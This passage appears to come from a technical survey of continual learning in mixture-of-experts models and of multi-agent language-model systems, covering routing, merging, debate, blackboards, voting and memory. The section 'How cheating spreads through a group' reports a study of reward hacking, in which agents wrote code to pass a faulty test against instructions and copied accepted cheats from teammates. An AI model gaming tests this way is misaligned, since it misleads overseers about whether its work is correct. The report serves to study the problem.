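Chen, Huang and colleagues think the problem begins in the attention layer, before the router chooses an expert. Attention has several heads that gather different kinds of information from the surrounding tokens, and the transformer combines their outputs into one vector. The router chooses an expert using only this combined vector. Suppose one number in the vector is 1 for financial text and −1 for social media posts, and another is 1 for rare words and −1 for common ones. If the router adds these numbers, a rare word in a post and a common word in a financial report both score 0, so the router sends them to the same expert.

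To test this idea, the researchers used two of the TRACE tasks, which ask about the stance of Chinese posts and of statements on US monetary policy. Simple linear classifiers trained on the router's input easily detected four properties: the task, the stance, the token's frequency and its position. The researchers then grouped tokens by their combination of properties and compared how each group would change the weights in training. Tokens with the same combination pushed the weights in similar directions, while the similarity between different combinations was usually close to zero.

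Their measure of mixing is the effective number of combinations that an expert handles. If $p_c$ is the proportion of the expert's old-task tokens that have combination $c$, then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_c p_c^2}.$$

An expert with only one combination scores 1, and an expert with ten equally common combinations scores 10. If one combination makes up 70% of an expert's tokens and three others make up 10% each, the score is 1/(0.49 + 0.03), or about 1.9. After training on a new task, the loss on old tokens rose more in experts with higher scores.

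This association fits the diagnosis but does not prove it. The analysis controlled for the number of old tokens each expert handled, but experts that handle a more varied mix may also receive more new tokens. A similarity near zero also does not indicate a conflict, because when two groups push the weights in directions at right angles, a small step for one barely changes the loss for the other, as with the input (1, −1) in the two-weight example. The paper also proves that more mixing makes an expert more vulnerable, but the proof assumes that an update has at least some minimum chance of harming each unprotected combination by at least some minimum amount.

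Head-wise routing is a more direct test. It splits the vector into slices that correspond to the heads, gives each slice its own router and experts, and adds the results. With eight slices, each choosing one of four experts, 32 small experts allow 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. On the 0.6B model, this reduced forgetting from 11.2 points to 4.5.

The baseline in that comparison had the same number of active parameters, but only four experts and therefore four possible routes. Chen, Huang and colleagues also built a larger baseline that matched the head-wise version in total parameters and chose five of 26 experts, giving 65,780 possible combinations. This larger baseline still forgot 9.3 points, which is good evidence that separating the heads helped. The head-wise version's average accuracy was 3.6 points higher, but almost all of this gain came from the monetary policy task, where it scored 67.3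 against 40.5. On the other seven tasks, its average lead was less than half a point.

On the 8B model, head-wise routing reduced forgetting only from 5.5 points to 5.1. Using the larger model helped more, since even a single adapter on it forgot less than the baseline mixture on the smaller one. In a test apparently run on the 8B model, versions with two, four or eight slices scored between 52.6 and 54.5, below the baseline mixture's 55.1, and only the version with 16 scored higher. Task order also had a large effect. In one alternative order, the head-wise version forgot 9.6 points and the baseline 18.3.

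### A temporary expert and a set of masks

Other LoRA-based methods are designed to control which weights a new task can change. *CP-MoE* (Liu, Nguyen and Salim, 2026) uses a temporary expert to learn about each task before changing the permanent ones. Its language tests used eight permanent experts, and the temporary expert trained on just 10,000 tokens while everything else stayed fixed.

The temporary expert serves two purposes. First, the system measures how similarly the temporary expert and each permanent expert respond to the same tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. It adds 0.2 times this similarity to the router's score for that permanent expert. This slightly favors similar experts, making a perfectly similar one at most 1.22 times as likely to be chosen relative to a completely dissimilar one.

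Second, the system estimates each weight's importance to the task from how much changing that weight reduced the loss. If a weight rises by 0.1 while the loss is falling by 2 per unit of that weight, the system credits it with a reduction of 0.2. The system then discards the temporary expert and trains the permanent experts and the router. After the task, it adds these importance scores to those of the weights in the same positions in the permanent experts, with larger additions for more similar experts. During later tasks, the system penalizes changes to the important weights.

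In an ablation on eight language tasks, averaged over five runs, the penalty reduced forgetting from 2.28 points to 0.76, even though weights in the same position in two experts may do different jobs. When every expert got equal protection regardless of similarity, forgetting was 1.64 points. Adding the push to the router raised accuracy slightly, from 50.4 to 51.0, but did not reduce forgetting further, so the improvement in forgetting came mainly from protecting weights.

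In a separate test, removing the balancing loss increased forgetting from 0.62 points to 2.08 and reduced accuracy from 50.8 to 46.0. Li and colleagues' theory predicts that continued balancing eventually sends tasks to the wrong experts, but their experts had no penalty to protect them from a misrouted task, so this result does not necessarily contradict the theory.

*Mixtures of SubExperts for Large Language Continual Learning* (Kang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which tasks share a pool of adapter weights but each task uses only part of it. For every task, the system learns masks that select about 30% of the weights in the experts and the router. It also learns a key, a vector that represents the task. At test time, it compares the input with all the keys and applies the masks of the closest match.

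| | CP-MoE | Mixtures of SubExperts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | The original language model | The original language model |
| Still changes | The shared experts, subject to a penalty, and the router | Any adapter weights that the current task's masks select, including ones that earlier tasks use |
| Task information in training | A signal when each task starts | A task label |
| Choice of experts at test time | The router chooses from the input | The system infers the task from the input, then applies its masks |

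Mixtures of SubExperts scored 52.8 on TRACE with the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, with a backward transfer of −0.5. A single adapter scored 34.3, with a backward transfer of −18.5. When Kang and colleagues supplied the task label at test time in a similar configuration, accuracy was 54.9 and backward transfer was +0.05, so having to infer the task lowered accuracy by about two points.

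Most of the separation between tasks seems to come from the masks. The best configuration had only two experts and used both for every token, so the router only adjusted how much each contributed. With three experts, accuracy fell to about 50 and forgetting was between 2.0 and 2.7 points.

On a selection of language tasks from the SuperNI collection, Mixtures of SubExperts scored 60.7, close to the 61.9 it reached when it learned all the tasks together. Its backward transfer was positive, at +2.4 points, but that is not a reliable sign of success, because a version without sub-experts, sparse routing or task keys also had +1.5 while scoring only 37.7. The largest improvement, from 45.7 to about 60, came from training the system to match each input with its task key, so it still depended on finding the right module.

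Both papers use a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, but their SuperNI results are not directly comparable because they use different tasks from that collection. Both test a version of GainLoRA, which adds a gated adapter for each task. Its scores on old tasks rose slightly in Liu and colleagues' first task order but fell by 11.3 points in Kang and colleagues' first order.

Liu and colleagues' own comparison also gave mixed results. In one task order, CP-MoE was more accurate than O-LoRA but forgot slightly more, and in the other, a version of GainLoRA was better than CP-MoE on both measures. CP-MoE's clearest advantage in language was on seven tasks it had not trained on, where it scored about two points higher than the best alternative in both orders. On ten image question-answering tasks, it lost 0.35 points to forgetting, compared with 1.77 for an earlier mixture of experts.

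### Training experts apart and joining them

If developers have all the data at the start, they can avoid training on it in sequence by training experts separately and then merging them. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made three copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and trained one each on mathematics, computer code and Wikipedia. They then merged these three models and the original into a sparse model, using the four models' feed-forward layers as experts and averaging all other weights, including the attention layers and embeddings. Finally, they added a router and trained the whole model on 80 billion tokens from all the sources.

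The table gives the average of two tests in each area. The dense model continued training on the same data as the merged model, in the same two stages.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 | 8.6 | 16.8 | 37.4 |
| Mathematics specialist | 29.2 | 29.3 | 25.8 |
| Code specialist | 8.0 | 36.0 | 20.7 |
| Wikipedia specialist | 7.4 | 13.1 | 39.5 |
| Dense model, all the data | 18.3 | 25.8 | 39.6 |
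| Merged model | 27.4 | 34.0 | 41.0 |

The specialists forgot a great deal, and the code specialist lost almost half of the original model's score on factual knowledge. Merging recovered that knowledge but lowered the scores in mathematics and code by about two points each. The comparison with the dense model controls only for data, because the merged model uses 11.1 billion parameters per token instead of 6.7 billion and has even more in total.

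A stricter comparison is with a sparse model whose four experts all started as copies of the original and trained together. Trained on the same data, this model averaged 46.3 over a wider set of tests, while the merged model averaged 47.9. When the jointly trained model used slightly more computation than the merged model, but less than half as many tokens, it averaged 47.3. Separate training therefore had a modest benefit for a given amount of computation, mainly because it needed less computation per token and could use more data.

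The final stage of training on all the sources is a form of replay. It updates the attention layers, embeddings and router, and in the main version also the experts. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues froze the experts in a shorter run, the average score hardly changed, which suggests that this stage mostly trains the shared layers and router to work with the experts. Without a balancing loss, the router almost stopped using the code expert, and the score on one coding test fell from 27.4 to 19.5. *Flexible and Effective Mixing of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that merged models can often do well without router training, although it helped with mathematics.

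A method that needs everyone's data at the end is of limited use if the data are private or arrive later. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, avoided this requirement by fixing the shared parts in advance. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on public text and gave it to each simulated data owner. Each owner adds a second expert alongside the public one and trains only that expert and its row of router weights, while the public expert and the attention layers stay frozen. The developer then merges the results by collecting the experts and stacking their router rows into one matrix.

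The frozen parts have a role similar to Hearsay-II's standard form for hypotheses, because every new expert learns to work with the same inputs and the same public expert. In a test with four experts, the mathematics score was 51.5 with this training and 19.3 when the specialists trained without the frozen public expert. However, each new expert learns to compete only with the public expert, not with the other new ones. Shi and colleagues therefore subtracted a small amount from the new experts' router scores, which raised the average from 45.8 to 46.7.

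The four-expert version of FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 after some extra router training on public text. A sparse model trained on the pooled data averaged 46.3 with the same training computation, which allowed it to use only half as much data. It averaged 51.5 with the same data and twice the computation. Keeping the data apart was therefore an efficient use of computation, but it lowered accuracy when computation was plentiful.

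The full FlexOlmo has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active, and uses four of its eight experts per token. Merging again lost some of the specialists' skill. The merged model scored 48.5 in mathematics, compared with 53.1 for the specialist, and 17.2 in code, compared with 21.0. On news writing, it scored 80.7, higher than the specialist's 77.7. The extra router training caused most of the loss in mathematics, because the merged model scored 52.1 without it.

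Going from four experts to eight also gives some indication of how well old skills survive when new modules are added. The old experts do not change, but the router has more options and could choose the wrong one. On the eight groups of tests that Shi and colleagues used for both versions, the average score without extra router training went from 46.7 to 46.4. The larger version's tests used more questions, so the difference may mean nothing. There is no sign of serious forgetting, although one group, which required written answers, fell from 58.6 to 53.2.

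After its news expert was removed, FlexOlmo got worse at writing news but did about as well as before on unrelated tests. No other part of the model had trained on the news data, so removing that expert and its router row also removed everything the model had learned from that data. Removing an expert from a Branch-Train-MiX model does not guarantee this, because averaging and joint training leave traces of every data source in the shared layers.

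## Groups of language models as societies of agents, 2023 to 2026

From 2023, researchers also built groups in which every module is a complete language model, unlike FlexOlmo's experts, which share one set of attention layers and cannot work alone. Researchers call these models agents. An agent can usually work through a task in several steps and use tools such as web search. The agents in a group are often copies of one model with different instructions. They exchange messages in ordinary language, so nobody has to design a code for them.

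Research on groups of language models revived the older vocabulary. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites Minsky's Society of Mind as an inspiration. *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a design based on systems like Hearsay-II.

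### One round of debate

Du and colleagues asked two copies of ChatGPT for the total number of gems in a treasure chest holding 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first copy settled on 40 rubies by trial and error and answered 225. The second calculated 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, and correctly answered 595.

The program then sent each agent the other's full reply with a request for an updated answer. The first agent corrected the number of rubies to 140 but wrongly subtracted 35 from the emeralds, and answered 560. The second kept its answer. After one more exchange, both answered 595. The agents are never told which reply is right, so debate helps only if they tend to adopt the correct reasoning.

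The table gives results for 100 problems of each kind. The debates had three agents and two rounds.

| Method | Arithmetic | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One agent, reviewing its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Majority vote of several agents | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% |

Debate did much better than voting on arithmetic, but its four-point lead in school mathematics is within the margin of error. The agents sometimes reached the right answer when all had started with wrong ones, which a vote cannot do, but they also sometimes agreed confidently on a wrong answer. Debate had an advantage in the comparison, because every extra round used another reply from each agent.

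### Volunteering for a request

Salemi and colleagues' system answers questions about data when nobody has said which files contain the answer. A language model first groups the files by name. Each group gets a file agent, which inspects samples of its files in advance. Another agent can search the web.

A main agent works on the question. When it needs data, it posts a request on the blackboard that describes the data without naming a helper. Every helper reads the request and decides whether it can contribute. If a file agent volunteers, it names the relevant files, supplies code for loading them and explains their contents. The replies go to a separate board that only the main agent can read, so the helpers cannot influence one another. The main agent then decides what to use, and can post another request. In one example, three of the eight helpers replied, and together they identified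 all the files needed.

Hearsay-II used a scheduler to choose which module acted next, whereas here each helper rates its own suitability, much as modules in earlier networks did with familiarity scores. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a system closer to Hearsay-II, in which a control unit selects agents based on the question, their abilities and the current contents of the board.

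Salemi and colleagues compared volunteering with having a main agent assign work to helpers by name. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, volunteering raised the average score on three benchmarks from 24.0% to 28.5%, and it also did better with the three other models they tried. However, it cost about 1.8 times as much per question. Every helper considers every request, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

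### When three votes are worth only one

Collective aggregation depends on the members making different mistakes. Suppose three voters answer questions with two possible answers, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.$$

If three voters are each right on 70% of the questions and err independently, their majority vote is right on 78.4%. If they always err together, the vote stays at 70%, and adding more voters with the same errors does not change that. A vote can also do worse than its members. If each of the three possible pairs errs together on a different 15% of the questions, every voter is still right on 70%, but the majority vote is right on only 55%.

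Language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, which is the score perfect routing would have reached. When models failed on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying architecture. Most debates use copies of a single model, which is an extreme case of this similarity.

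A method that only selects among models' answers cannot correctly answer a question that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that such questions made up 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, so even a perfect router could score no higher than 94.8%. The paper found none among 130 graduate science questions, so the difficulty there was in identifying which model was right.

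### Mixing models or sampling the best one

A mixture of agents collects answers from several models and has another model, the aggregator, combine them into one. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the answers should come from different models. They compared one answer from each of six models with six answers from the strongest of those models, using the same aggregator. On a test of following instructions, a judge model rated the combined answers from the six models above reference answers 59.1% of the time. The figure was 65.7% when all six answers came from the strongest model, and 53.1% for a single answer from that model. Because the models differed in size, the two methods used only roughly equal amounts of computation.

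In another experiment, Li and colleagues tried 13 ways of filling six places with three small models specialised in general knowledge, code and mathematics.

| System | Knowledge | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from the best model for the task | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of the 13 mixed groups | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Six answers from the best model for the task | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |

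For code and mathematics, even the best mixed group did worse than one answer from the right specialist. But choosing that specialist requires knowing what kind of task it is, which a task label indicates. When the three kinds of question arrived together without labels, the best mixed group scored 60.0% and six samples from the best all-round model scored 59.7%. Using the right specialist for each question scored 62.7%. Mixing therefore made up only 0.3 of the 3.0 percentage points between the best all-round model and the right specialists.

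Li and colleagues also found that, across many groups, more accurate members and more diverse answers both improved results, as the ensemble error identity would suggest, but that accuracy mattered more.

### Which tasks gain from more agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models on six benchmarks of tasks that take many steps. The models worked alone and in four kinds of group, for a total of 260 configurations. The groups and the single agents had the same tools and the same limit on total steps. The table gives average success rates for the single agent and two of the group designs. In one, a coordinator divides the work and checks the results. In the other, the agents work independently and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.

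| Task | One agent | Group with a coordinator | Independent group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |

Agents that debated one another did slightly better than the single agent on office work (66%) and web research (35%). Across all tasks and group designs, the average relative change from using a group was −0.3%.

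The records of individual runs help explain the differences. In financial analysis, one agent can study regulation, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, and the coordinator can then combine their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft might take three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft. But the group used up steps without progress by assigning one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

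Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents generally stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This threshold is at best a rough guide, because groups gained little or nothing on web research and command-line tasks, even though single agents scored well below 45% on them. The strongest models in the study included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The independent groups did not vote, so their poor results provide little evidence about voting.

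The budgets may not have been fully equal either. Kim and colleagues matched the number of steps but report that groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. This extra computation makes the groups' losses in Minecraft more striking, but it could also account for some of their gain in financial analysis.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five group designs, using four models and equal limits on reasoning tokens. The questions required combining several facts. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8%, debate 38.8%, and an ensemble whose judge picked the best answer 33.3%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent scored 42.6% and the other two 42.0%, so the larger budget nearly closed the gap.

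Tran and Kiela explain why a single agent might have the advantage. If $Y$ is the right answer, $C$ is everything a single agent can read, and $M$ is the set of messages that a group derives from $C$, then

$$I(Y; M) \leq I(Y; C),$$

where $I$ measures how much information one quantity carries about another. Summarising the context in messages can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. This assumes that the single agent makes full use of what it reads. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, a group that worked in sequence did better than the single agent. The inequality also ignores the effort of finding the answer. An arithmetic problem contains all the information needed to solve it, yet a single ChatGPT agent still got a third of Du and colleagues' problems wrong.

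### How cheating spreads through a group

Models with similar training share errors even if they never interact, and interaction can add more shared errors. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) showed this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed it. They were instructed not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if a task was impossible. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

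When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier programs, each labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. A more controlled experiment changed only the number of accepted cheats in the record, and going from none to one raised cheating from 44% to 96%. The 44% rate was probably so high because agents were also told that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted, which also raised cheating in other experiments.

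A rough calculation shows that this can make a majority less reliable than an agent working alone. If three agents each cheat 7% of the time independently, two or more of them cheat only 1.4% of the time. Now suppose they work in turn and read the earlier programs. The first still cheats 7% of the time, but each later agent cheats 94% of the time if the record contains an accepted cheat and 4% of the time if it does not. Two or more then cheat about 10% of the time, compared with 7% for an agent working alone.

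Rejecting the cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then had a cheat in their record still cheated. Agents may learn from the record how to cheat, as well as what is allowed.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which received the latest programs, unlabelled, from six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating, which reached 12% after three further rounds instead of 30%. Such dependence is not inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which its record contained an accepted cheat.

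### Forgetting without overwriting

All of Vaid's agents had fixed weights, so text alone changed their behaviour. The effect carried over when a second problem, with an empty record, followed in the same conversation. Among agents that had earlier been able to see an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. One task can therefore interfere with the next through the text that a model carries forward.

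Adding an agent to a group does not change the other models' weights. Neither does adding a written memory, in which a program stores records of past tasks and puts the relevant ones into the model's prompt. As with frozen modules, the system still has to find the right agent or record. Suppose the program retrieves the five records most similar to the current task, and one of them is useful. If later tasks add five misleading records that look more similar, the useful record stays in storage but no longer reaches the prompt, and the agent performs as if it had forgotten it.

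In *PATH-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of forgetting in eight systems that combined the same frozen language model with different memories or collections of skills. Each system first attempted a test task, then gained experience from five other tasks chosen because they were likely to help. It then went on to 100 more tasks, returning to the test task at intervals. Attempts at the test task added nothing to the memory.

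Yang and colleagues' forgetting score averages the drops below the test-task score reached after the first five tasks. A separate score averages the rises above that level. Because each score counts changes in only one direction, chance variation alone can make both positive, so the difference between them is more informative. On coding tasks, a simple memory that retrieved similar past interactions had average drops of 18.1 points and average rises of 3.1 when most of the later tasks were likely to interfere, a net loss of 15 points. Its average score was still 5 points above its first attempt, which implies that the first five tasks, which were helpful, had raised it by about 20 points and that later experience then erased three-quarters of the gain.

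Memory did not always help overall. When most of the later tasks were likely to help, the frozen model averaged 70.2% on coding without any memory. The eight memory systems ranged from 65.6% to 73.9%, and four scored below the model alone. The best system for coding did slightly worse than the model without memory on tasks that required tools. Yang and colleagues then added a filter that chose which stored experience to use for each new task, and it consistently reduced forgetting. *LifeMem* (2026) also tests agent memories on tasks in sequence and reports their backward transfer.

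The debate and blackboard experiments do not test whether old abilities survive as new agents join. One advantage of volunteering is that a new file agent can judge requests for itself, so no router needs retraining. But the new agent could also wrongly volunteer for requests that an older agent handles well, and the main agent would then have to choose between their replies.

In all these systems, the language model itself learns nothing from its tasks. If the program deletes the memory, the model performs as it did before the tasks, and every record it uses takes up space in the prompt. Du and colleagues suggested training the original model on the results of its debates. That would store the improvement in the weights, where later training could overwrite it.
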